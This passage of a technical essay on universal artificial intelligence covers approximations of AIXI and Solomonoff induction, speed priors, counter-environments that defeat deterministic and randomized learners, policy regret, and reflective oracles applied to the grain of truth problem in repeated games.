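*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that could run on realistic problems. It combines two existing algorithms, one that learns to predict observations and rewards and another that uses these predictions to plan.

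The agent writes its history as a string of bits. Each hypothesis is a *prediction suffix tree*, which uses at most the last *D* bits to assign a probability to the next one. For example, a tree might assign probability 0.3 to a 1 after 01. *Context tree weighting*, the CTW in the name, averages the predictions of all such trees and gives simple trees more weight. Calculating this average directly would take a number of steps that grows like 2^(2^*D*), but context tree weighting takes time proportional to *D*. The trees' probabilities come from counts. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

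A small example shows how the counter-environment defeats this agent. With D = 1, the predicted reward can depend on the current action but nothing earlier. The agent plans one round ahead and chooses *up* if the actions look equally good.

The agent initially estimates that each action has a 1/2 probability of being rewarded. It tries *up* and receives 0, which lowers its estimate for *up* more than its estimate for *down*. It then tries *down* and receives 0, which makes the estimates equal again. The agent alternates between the two actions forever and never receives a reward. From the second round on, it would have been rewarded every time if it had repeated its previous action. No tree with D = 1 can express this rule, because it depends on the previous action. The agent's predictions nevertheless become very accurate. After 100 unrewarded tries of each action, it gives a reward on the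 next try a probability below 0.5 per cent.

A larger D would let the agent represent this rule, but it would also change the agent's behaviour and therefore the environment. In general, the agent's choices depend on counts that go back to the first round, so a tree that uses only the last D bits cannot reproduce the agent's counter-environment.

Even if its hypothesis class contained the true environment, the agent could still make bad decisions, because it does not plan exactly. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures from the model and spends more samples on promising actions. The estimates converge to those of an exact planner as the number of samples grows, but a real agent has to stop sampling and act. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, Veness and colleagues used 500 simulations per decision. Because the simulations use random numbers, the counter-environment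 described here is for an agent with a fixed random seed.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that averages the rewards from random futures after each first action. The agent did about as well as before in most of their eight smaller test domains. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the average reward per round fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They attribute the similar results elsewhere to their choice of modest domains, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

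They mention that designers can combine two mixtures into a larger one, so one could add the old agent's counter-environment as a further hypothesis. This would take a lot of computation. If the old agent uses 500 simulations of 10 rounds each, it simulates 5,000 rounds per decision. The new agent must reproduce one of those decisions to predict a single round under the new hypothesis. If it also simulates 5,000 rounds per decision and uses the new hypothesis in all of them, each decision requires 25 million rounds of the old agent's simulations.

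### Giving slow hypotheses less weight

A *speed prior* does not exclude slow programs but gives them less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over every program p that prints x,

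where ℓ(p) is the program's length and t(p, x) is the time it takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit of length.

This prior predicts well if a program can estimate the data source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. If a program can print the sequence in polynomial time, the number of prediction errors in the first n bits grows only in proportion to log n.

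Filan and colleagues use an adversarial sequence to prove that no program can closely approximate S in polynomial time. If a program could, it could also be used to generate the approximation's adversarial sequence in polynomial time. The approximation would then make only about log n errors on that sequence, but the sequence is constructed so that the approximation gets every bit wrong.

A simple calculation shows how slow the adversarial sequence must be. Like any predictor, S gives the first n bits of its own adversarial sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n). Suppose a program of ℓ bits prints these n bits in T steps. This program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ)/T to S, so

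2^(−ℓ)/T ≤ 2^(−n), and therefore T ≥ 2^(n−ℓ).

If ℓ = 1,000, printing the first 1,100 bits takes at least 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. The program is one of the hypotheses, but its weight falls so quickly as the sequence grows that a predictor using the prior never learns to predict the sequence.

Filan and colleagues show that a program can approximate Schmidhuber's prior in at most exponential time and their own in at most doubly exponential time. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. They observe that both speed priors and Solomonoff's prior succeed on a certain class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves.

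One can also fix a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and learns sources that satisfy a particular polynomial limit. It is much faster than S, but whatever limit is chosen, it cannot learn some sources with a slightly higher polynomial limit.

These results concern predictors. For an agent that planned with a speed prior, the counter-environment would run both the prior and the planner. The environment's program would be among the agent's hypotheses, but it would lose weight as its running time increased. The zero-weight derivation applies only if that weight stays above some fixed level, so it does not show that the agent must eventually depart from its policy, and the agent could earn 0 forever despite having the right hypothesis.

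### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

Another approach is to train a neural network to continue sequences produced by many randomly chosen programs, each run for a limited time. As the limits are loosened, the distribution of these sequences comes closer to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg cites *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, as an example of approximating the prior with finite limits.

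A trained network has no explicit list of hypotheses. The nearest equivalent is the set of programs that generated its training data, although the network may learn some of their patterns poorly and may also generalize to other patterns. Once its weights are fixed, the network is a computable predictor, and generating each new bit of its adversarial sequence requires only one run of the network.

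This sequence is unlikely to appear in the training data. A program that contains the network must include all its weights, which take up 160 million bits for a network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each. That is too long to come up by chance. A much shorter program could generate the training data and retrain the network from the same random seed, but it would have to finish training before it printed anything, which is too slow for the time limit. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so under it the short program gives the sequence far more weight than the long one does.

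If the network reads only the last N bits, its adversarial sequence is eventually periodic. Each new bit depends only on the N bits before it, so the sequence starts to repeat as soon as the same N bits occur again. This happens within about 2^N steps, because there are only 2^N strings of N bits. The network's weights no longer change, so it fails on this repeating pattern forever.

A designer could turn such a network into an agent by training it to predict observations and rewards and then adding a planner. The counter-environment would run both the network and the planner. The agent could fail because the network has not learned a reward pattern or because of how the planner chooses among the predicted outcomes, and the lack of reward alone would not show which.

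### Universal agents from 2025 and 2026

The recent paper *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* introduces *joint AIXI*, which uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history, including the agent's actions. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only observations and rewards. Reflective AIXI gives its hypotheses access to an oracle.

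Treating actions as data can make learning harder. In an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as the reward, there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1, even though the rule is simple. This follows from the theorem about sequences in which every bit appears twice, which Leike and Hutter used to show that no program can approximate Solomonoff's predictions from below. No program generates such a sequence of actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

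Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 solves this problem for deterministic computable environments. The predictions then converge to the correct ones whatever the agent does. These environments include the counter-environment of any deterministic program that approximates joint AIXI. But even if the agent's predictions are accurate for the actions it takes, that does not imply it will choose well.

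The guarantee that AIXI earns at least w in another policy's counter-environment also does not carry over directly to joint AIXI. In joint AIXI, taking an action increases the weight of hypotheses that predicted it, before any reward arrives. After a long history of following π, a departure from π therefore shifts weight to hypotheses that predicted a departure. The earlier proof does not show that these hypotheses also predict a reward for it.

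Kim and Lee's 2026 model-free agent has hypotheses about its future return, the total reward over a certain number of steps. A deterministic computable version would have a counter-environment that runs the agent's learning rule and its method of choosing actions. The agent's return there would always be 0, and a hypothesis that predicts a return of 0 would always be correct. Kim and Lee's agent sometimes acts at random, so the deterministic construction does not apply to it.

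### Whether the ideal is worth approximating

Every deterministic program fails in some computable environment, so none inherits the guarantee that makes Solomonoff's prior special. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the prior gives researchers very little guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits, because one can design the machine to run only that predictor within those limits. The usual defence of Solomonoff's prior applies equally to every universal machine, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. It also gives no reason to expect one approximation to predict better than another in the near future.

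Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that Sven Neth published in 2023. Critics of Solomonoff's theory complain that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and is incomputable. Defenders answer the first complaint by saying that predictors based on different machines eventually agree, and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers, because the approximations may never agree with each other.

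The earlier example of a simple mixture illustrates this. The first predictor gives weight 1/2 to all ones and 1/2 to a fair coin. The second gives 1/2 to all ones, 1/4 to a fair coin and 1/4 to the sequence 0111…. If the data are 0111…, the first predictor gives each bit after the initial 0 a probability of 1/2 of being 1. The second gives the next bit a probability of 5/6 of being 1, and this rises towards 1 with more data, so the two predictors increasingly disagree.

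Proponents reply that AIXI is a standard and was never meant to be an algorithm. Veness and colleagues compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines good decisions without specifying how to compute them. They see their own agent as evidence that the theory can guide practical design. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* similarly suggests deriving specialized models from AIXI by restricting its hypotheses. It cites the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing statistical models, which it says researchers derived from Solomonoff's theory in this way. It also claims to have reduced the problem of AI to questions of computation, but concedes that this is not a practical solution. It calls using AIXI to find the shortest route through a set of cities overkill, because doing so replaces a hard problem with an incomputable one.

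Some guarantees still hold for computable agents. Veness and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent does, the expected total squared error of a mixture's predictions is at most ln(1/w) if the mixture gives the true environment weight w. For w = 2^(−20), this is about 14 over the agent's entire run. If the mixture does not include the true environment, the bound uses the weight of a hypothesis that it does include, and adds a measure of how much that hypothesis differs from the true environment. Their agent does not strictly give the true environment positive weight, because the probabilities in its trees can take any value between 0 and 1, and no single setting of them has positive weight. But the extra error grows slowly enough that the average error per prediction still tends to 0 for environments that its trees can describe.

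The reply therefore successfully defends AIXI as a source of designs, but it does not answer Sterkenburg's main objection. The surviving guarantee depends on which environments the designer includes and how the designer weights them, and AIXI's theory gives little help with either choice. Veness and colleagues say that their agent will perform poorly where short context trees predict badly, and that it could not realistically cope with real-world images or audio. Its good results are much stronger evidence that context trees suit the tasks they tested than that moving closer to AIXI improves an agent in general.

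## Whether choosing at random escapes the argument

A deterministic policy gets no reward in its counter-environment because the environment can compute the policy's next action. If the policy instead uses coin tosses to choose, and the environment has no access to the results, the environment can no longer compute the action. But it can still compute how likely each action is and reward the less likely one.

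The coins must be genuinely random. Most software uses a pseudorandom generator, which computes its coin tosses from a starting number called the seed. A policy with a fixed seed is a deterministic program, so its counter-environment can run the generator too, and the policy earns 0.

### Paying for the less likely action

Let π be a policy that returns a probability for *up* and a probability for *down*. Its counter-environment is the following program:

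```
function reward(history, action):
    q = estimate(π, history, ε)   # probability of up, to within ε
    if q > 1/2:
        paying = down
    else:
        paying = up
    if action == paying:
        return 1
    return 0
```

As with adversarial sequences, the environment's program estimates π's probability of taking *up*, because an exact comparison with 1/2 might never finish. Suppose that π's action at step t depends on the t-th program in a list of all programs. If that program halts after n steps, π takes *up* with probability 1/2 + 2^(−n−1). If it never halts, π takes *up* with probability exactly 1/2. These probabilities are computable, since running the t-th program for 20 steps gives the probability to within a millionth. But deciding whether the probability is above 1/2 would mean deciding whether the t-th program halts, and no program can do that for every t. An environment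 that had to finish the exact comparison before returning a reward would run forever at some step.

If the estimate q is above 1/2, the true probability of *up* is above 1/2 − ε, so π takes *down*, the rewarded action, with probability below 1/2 + ε. If q is at most 1/2, the environment rewards *up*, which π takes with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Either way, π's expected reward in each round is at most 1/2 + ε, compared with at most 1/2 if the environment used the exact probability.

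With k actions, the environment estimates π's probability of choosing each action to within ε/2 and rewards the action with the lowest estimate. Some action has a true probability of at most 1/k, so the lowest estimate is at most 1/k + ε/2, and the true probability of the rewarded action is at most 1/k + ε. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, π's expected reward is at most 0.11 per round.

A deterministic program can earn 1 in every round by running the environment's estimation routine on the same history and taking the action that will pay. The gap between the best attainable value and π's value is therefore at least 1 − 1/k − ε after every history. Over many rounds, π is unlikely to earn much more than its expected reward. With two actions and ε = 0.01, the chance that its average reward over 10,000 rounds exceeds 0.53 is below 1 in 2,000.

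Adding a little randomness raises the learner's reward only slightly. Suppose the learner from the six-round table, which counts how often each action has been better, follows its preference 95 per cent of the time and takes the other action 5 per cent of the time. The environment rewards only the other action, so the learner earns 0.05 per round on average. Its random moves don't change what it learns, because it can infer which action was better from whichever reward it receives. The rewarded actions are therefore still 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so an agent that always plays 0 still earns 1/2 per round on average.

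### The question Lattimore and Hutter left open

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers only deterministic programs. They left open whether a program with access to random bits could be weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, but wrote, "we feel this is unlikely". They also said that such a program would be a good solution to the problem their theorem poses for general AI, if true random noise exists.

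Lattimore and Hutter's own policy is incomputable. At each step i, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/i. The burst lasts about log i steps, during which the policy chooses actions by coin toss. Otherwise it takes the first environment that fits the history from a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments, and acts optimally for that one. They give two reasons why no program can do this: it needs random sequences, and no program can find the first environment that fits. A program with a random number generator would have the random sequences but still could not find that environment.

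The bound of 1/2 + ε implies that no policy whose action probabilities are computable from the history is weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of deterministic computable environments. The counter-environment is deterministic and computable, and the policy's value there falls short of the optimal value by nearly 1/2 or more at every step, under any discounting. The open question seems to have no published answer, although the argument needs only a short addition to the original proof.

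The condition on the probabilities matters because the environment must finish its estimate. Any program that tosses fresh coins at each step and halts with probability 1 satisfies it. For example, a program can choose *up* with probability 1/3 by tossing a coin twice, taking *up* after two heads, taking *down* after one head and one tail, and starting again after two tails. The environment can run this program on all possible strings of tosses and add 2^(−n) to an action's total whenever a run halts after n tosses. After strings of up to six tosses, the totals are 21/64 for *up* and 42/64 for *down*. These add up to 63/64, so the estimate for *up* is within 1/64 of the true probability. If a program could run forever with positive probability, the totals would not approach 1 and the environment could not determine when to stop, but such a program would sometimes fail to act.

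A policy may also depend on old coin tosses that the history does not record. Lattimore and Hutter's policy does this, since nothing in the history marks the start of a burst. The environment then has to average over all the tosses that would have led to the agent's past actions, which requires dividing by the probability of those actions and fails if that probability is 0. The environment can avoid this by rewarding *up* whenever the probability of the past actions is below about ε/4^t at step t. There are only 2^(t−1) possible sequences of past actions at that step, so the chance that the policy ever produces such an unlikely one is below ε. If it never does, its expected reward in each round is again at most 1/2 + ε. The policy therefore fails with probability at least 1 − ε, while the weak standard requires success with probability 1.

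The result does not extend to limit-computable policies. Leike constructs one that meets the weak standard in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, if the agent's horizon does not grow too quickly. The policy is based on BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. It replaces BayesExp's optimal plans with nearly optimal ones whose error shrinks over time. Because this policy is only limit-computable, the environment cannot complete its estimate. The same applies to policies that take their random choices from a reflective oracle.

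### Predictors and forecasters that use chance

The idea of estimating the probabilities predates the open question. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which Lattimore and Hutter cite for their trick, applies the idea to programs that guess the next bit of a sequence at random. Each bit of the sequence is the one the program is less likely to guess, so the program is right with a probability not significantly above 1/2. Legg concludes that randomness complicates the analysis without avoiding the problem, and considers only deterministic predictors afterward.

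Legg traces the probabilistic version to Philip Dawid and Vladimir V'yugin, who studied *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1982 Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but he thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that any forecaster would be calibrated whatever the weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out by describing weather in which the true chance of rain is always a function of the forecast, and for some forecasts the two differ.

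Dawid's comment on that paper gave a simpler example, essentially the forecaster's adversarial sequence, in which it rains if the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. Belot points out that this defeats even a very weak form of calibration that checks only two groups of days: those with forecasts below 1/2, when it always rains, and the rest, when it never does.

Randomness helps a forecaster pass this kind of test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be approximately calibrated on every sequence, with a probability that tends to 1. The weather may depend on the probabilities used in the draw, but not on its result. Suppose it rains every other day and the forecaster announces 49 or 51 per cent at random. It rains on about half of the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are approximately calibrated, but the forecaster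 never learns the pattern.

More demanding tests expose such ignorance. A test can use a computable rule to select days based on past weather, such as all days that follow a dry one. V'yugin's *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting* (2006) extends the 1998 theorem that Legg cites. It describes a program that uses coin tosses to generate a sequence of rainy and dry days. With probability as close to 1 as desired, the same sequence defeats every deterministic computable forecaster, meaning that for each forecaster, some computable rule selects days on which the average forecast does not approach the frequency of rain.

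V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, proves a similar theorem for forecasters that choose at random, provided a program can compute the probability that they announce a number below 1/2. For each such forecaster, a computable rule selects days on which the forecasts fail. The total error on these days, divided by the total number of days so far, keeps returning to about 1/16 or more.

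Unlike a counter-environment, which defeats one policy, V'yugin's sequences defeat all computable forecasters. No program can print such a sequence without random bits, since a forecaster that ran the same program would predict it perfectly. V'yugin's theorem therefore does not apply to Putnam's demand that a predictor learn every computable pattern, but Legg's construction does, because it produces a computable sequence.

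### Nearly matching the best fixed action

An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin in every round earns 1/2 per round on average whenever exactly one of them is rewarded, including in its own counter-environment. But it also earns only 1/2 on average if the same action is always rewarded.

Methods from *prediction with expert advice* do better, because they choose at random but gradually favour the actions that have done well. One of them, EXP3, receives only the reward of the action it takes, and corrects for this by giving more weight to the results of actions it rarely tries. The usual measure of its performance is *regret*, the reward that the best fixed action would have collected in the same rounds minus the reward that the learner collected. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) bounds EXP3's expected regret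 over T rounds with k actions by √(7Tk ln k). With two actions, this bound is about 312 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound per round falls to 0.003.

In EXP3's own counter-environment, exactly one of the two actions earns a reward of 1 in each round. The rewards for *up* and *down* over 10,000 rounds therefore add up to 10,000, and one of the actions has an expected total of at least 5,000. EXP3 earns at least 5,000 − 312 = 4,688 on average.

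| Learner | Reward per round if one action always pays | Reward per round in its own counter-environment |
|---|---|---|
| Counts wins, never random | close to 1 | 0 |
| Same, but 5 per cent random | close to 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EXP3 over 10,000 rounds | at least 0.968 | 0.468 to 0.5 + ε |

EXP3 thus learns a simple environment almost as well as the deterministic learner and avoids that learner's total failure. Its regret against a fixed action is close to 0 per round, but it falls short of the program that tracks the rewarded action by about 1/2 per round. No other way of using random bits can reduce that shortfall by more than ε.

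### When the opponent reacts to the comparison

Regret compares the agent with a fixed action but doesn't account for how the environment would have responded to that action. If the agent had always played *up*, the history would have been different, and the counter-environment might have rewarded different actions. Arora and colleagues describe the comparison as imagining an opponent who reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent secretly plays others. They propose *policy regret*, which reruns the whole game with the fixed action from the beginning.

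A learner can have small ordinary regret and large policy regret. Consider a version of EXP3 that changes its probabilities only after a reward of 0, by making the action it has just taken less likely. An agent that always plays *down* in this learner's counter-environment earns 0 in the first round, because the environment rewards *up* when the probabilities are equal. The environment's copy of the learner then gives *down* the lower probability, and since a reward of 1 doesn't change the probabilities, the environment rewards *down* in every later round. The learner itself earns about 1/2 per round, so its policy regret is about 1/2 per round even though its ordinary regret is small.

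Another version of the learner changes its probabilities only after a reward of 1, by making the rewarded action more likely. Always playing *up* would earn a reward in the first round and never again, because the copy would then be more likely to play *up* than *down*. Always playing *down* would also earn almost nothing. The learner does far better than either fixed action would. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves in general that low external regret does not imply low policy regret, nor does low policy regret imply low external regret.

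Arora and colleagues prove that no learner, random or not, can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Their opponent picks some action that the learner takes in the first round with positive probability p. If the learner takes it, every later reward is 0, and otherwise every later reward is 1. The learner loses about p per round on average compared with an agent that always plays a different action. Nothing the learner does after the first round matters, so it is asymptotically optimal by both standards. In a counter-environment, by contrast, an agent that starts tracking the rewarded action at any time gets a reward of 1 in every round from then on.

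Arora and colleagues also show that low policy regret is possible if the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as if the learner had always played that action, so the learner can estimate what the fixed action is worth. With EXP3, the policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). This result generally does not apply to counter-environments, because they run the policy on the entire history.

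A learner can also compare itself with strategies instead of fixed actions. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) combines an expert method with an infinite class of strategies. The resulting learner performs "in a certain sense" almost as well as any computable strategy, though it converges very slowly. If the learner's action probabilities are computable, this guarantee cannot apply to average reward in every computable environment. In its own counter-environment with two actions, such a learner earns at most 1/2 + ε per round, while the computable strategy that always takes the rewarded action earns 1.

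## Reflective oracles and opponents that model each other

A counter-environment runs the agent's policy without being run by it in turn. When two learners play against each other, however, each may try to predict the other. Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies with the actions *up* and *down*. The matcher earns 1 if the actions agree, the mismatcher earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. Each program has the other's source code and as much time as it needs.

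Neither program can predict the other by running it, because the matcher would run the mismatcher, which would run the matcher, and so on forever. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that no other method can give both programs correct predictions. If the matcher plays *up* and the mismatcher predicts this, the mismatcher plays *down*. But a matcher that predicted this would play *down* too, contrary to the assumption. Starting from *down* leads to the same contradiction. Giving both programs a halting oracle does not help, because a program with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another program that has one.

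Game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomize. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. The only equilibrium in a single round of matching pennies is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2. Players who know nothing about each other would still need some way to arrive at this equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

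In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that repeat forever, in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. They showed that if every player is Bayes-optimal and gives positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow, their play eventually comes close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

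The condition on the priors is hard to satisfy. Suppose the matcher's Bayes-optimal policy is missing from the class of policies the mismatcher considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding it changes the mismatcher's beliefs, which may change the mismatcher's Bayes-optimal policy. The new policy may be missing from the matcher's class, and adding it there may change the matcher's policy again. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to priors over that class.

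Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their class contains a policy that never defects first and, for each step t, a policy that cooperates until t and then defects forever. Every policy in the class defects forever once the other player has defected. A Bayes-optimal player with a prior over this class cooperates until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defects forever. That policy is in the class, whatever the prior. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some step on, and each outcome is an equilibrium.

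*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that adding *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, breaks this property. After both players defect in a round, every policy in the enlarged class defects. But a patient player who thinks the other is probably playing tit-for-tat should cooperate once, because this restores cooperation from the next round on.

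### What Nachbar, Foster and Young proved

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the difficulty is widespread. If the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, then in many repeated games each player chooses a policy that the other was certain would not occur. This resembles the earlier result that a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy gives its own counter-environment zero weight. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the conflict as four conditions that no class of policies can meet together:

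- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every policy in the class that randomizes, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

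Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the matcher's best response is a deterministic policy π. Swapping the action names in π gives the mismatcher a policy that beats π in every round. If the matcher learned to predict this policy, it could win every round, so π would not be a best response. The third condition extends the argument to randomized policies, because any action a nearly optimal policy takes with substantial probability must itself be nearly optimal.

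Nachbar's theorem covers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can guarantee a higher payoff by seeing the other's action first than by committing first. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because defecting always gives a higher payoff within a round. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, adds that to converge to equilibrium, players need to learn only optimal play, not every policy in a class. They can do this in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games.

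*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. A Bayes-optimal player has a reason to randomize only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If the random amounts come from a continuous distribution, exact equality has probability 0, so the players act deterministically. But two players in matching pennies cannot both predict and exploit each other's next move, so with probability 1 they fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to an equilibrium.

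### A device that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle to let programs reason about each other without running each other. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and it asks whether T returns 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may itself query the oracle. The oracle's answer is

- 1 if the probability is greater than p,
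- 0 if the probability is less than p,
- 0 or 1 if the probability equals p, possibly at random.

Each query has its own fixed probability of the answer 1, and repeated queries get independent answers.

The random answers prevent the usual contradiction. Consider a program that asks which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other:

```
function liar():
    answer = oracle(liar, 1/2)   # is liar's probability of returning 1 above 1/2?
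    return 1 - answer
```

A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, the program would return 1 with probability below 1/2, and the oracle would always have to answer 0, making q = 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, making q = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2. The program therefore returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

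A reflective oracle must satisfy these rules for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists. For certain finite sets of queries, they also show how to find suitable answer probabilities by computing a Nash equilibrium of a specially designed game.

### An environment that queries the oracle about the agent

The same device can replace the copy of the agent in a counter-environment:

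```
function reward(history, action):
    if oracle(agent, history, 1/2) == 1:   # is "up" the likelier action?
        paying = down
    else:
        paying = up
    if action == paying:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the agent knows this program and uses the oracle to choose the action with the higher value. It queries the oracle about a second program, which returns 1 with probability (V(*up*) − V(*down*) + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when *up* is better. For example, if *up* has value 0.7 and *down* has value 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent takes *up*. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

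Let p be the agent's probability of taking *up* after some history, and let s be the probability that *down* pays. The outcome follows in two steps:

1. *The best attainable value is 1/2.* If p is above 1/2, only *down* pays, so the agent's expected reward is 1 − p, which is below 1/2. If p is below 1/2, only *up* pays, and the expected reward is p. If p = 1/2, the expected reward is 1/2 for any s. The agent therefore never expects more than 1/2 in any round. Tossing a fair coin earns exactly 1/2, and the agent is optimal, so the best attainable value is 1/2 after every history.
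2. *The agent mixes evenly.* Since every future is worth 1/2, only the current reward matters. If s were below 1/2, *up* would be better, so the agent would take it for certain. But then the environment would pay only for *down*, making s = 1. If s were above 1/2, the agent would take *down* for certain, making s = 0. Hence s = 1/2. The oracle's answer can only be random if p is exactly 1/2.

| Agent | Its value in its counter-environment | Best attainable value |
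|---|---|---|
| Deterministic program | 0 | 1 |
| Program with private coin tosses | at most 1/2 + ε | 1 |
| Oracle agent that knows the environment | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a reflective oracle, both the agent's action and the rewarded action are random, whereas private coin tosses randomize only the agent's action. The oracle's answers to the agent and to the environment are independent, so no policy can earn more than 1/2 on average. The agent's value has risen and the best attainable value has fallen, which closes the gap that caused the original contradiction.

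The oracle helps only agents that take the environment into account. If the agent always takes *up*, the oracle always answers 1, and the environment rewards only *down*. An agent that always tosses a fair coin may also fail. Its probability of *up* is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer 1 every time, in which case always taking *down* would earn 1.

### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

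Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including all computable environments. If a program sometimes runs forever, its output probabilities sum to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs, so that every program defines a proper environment. For example, if a program returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle makes the probability of 1 some value between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0 gets the rest.

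The Bayesian mixture of this class is itself in the class, and a program with the oracle can follow a Bayes-optimal policy for it, as *Reflective AIXI* does. AIXI needed a stronger oracle to settle ties, but Reflective AIXI can settle them with a random answer. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents with priors over the same class. It also includes the environment above that queries the oracle about the agent. The zero-weight derivation does not exclude that environment, because it applied to an environment that always gives the agent a reward of 0 while another policy earns 1.

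The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to such agents, but did not construct the required class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues construct it and prove the result. If Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class repeat a known computable game forever, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The earlier paper also said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this is unnecessary. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up mixing the two actions nearly evenly, even though nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize.

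This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class fails the third condition. The class contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the action of the t-th program on the list and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the step matching its position, it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes there.

Foster and Young's argument also fails here because the class is countable and so cannot include payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's treatment of programs that never halt can shift the mixture's probabilities by just enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This solution is consistent, but it relies on the oracle to produce the exact ties that Foster and Young considered infinitely unlikely.

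It also matters that all players use the *same* oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any equilibrium of a game with two actions per player, some reflective oracle makes agents who know the game and each other's programs play that equilibrium. If two drivers can either both keep left or both keep right, the choice of oracle can determine which side they use. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for players in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

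### When the players do not know the game

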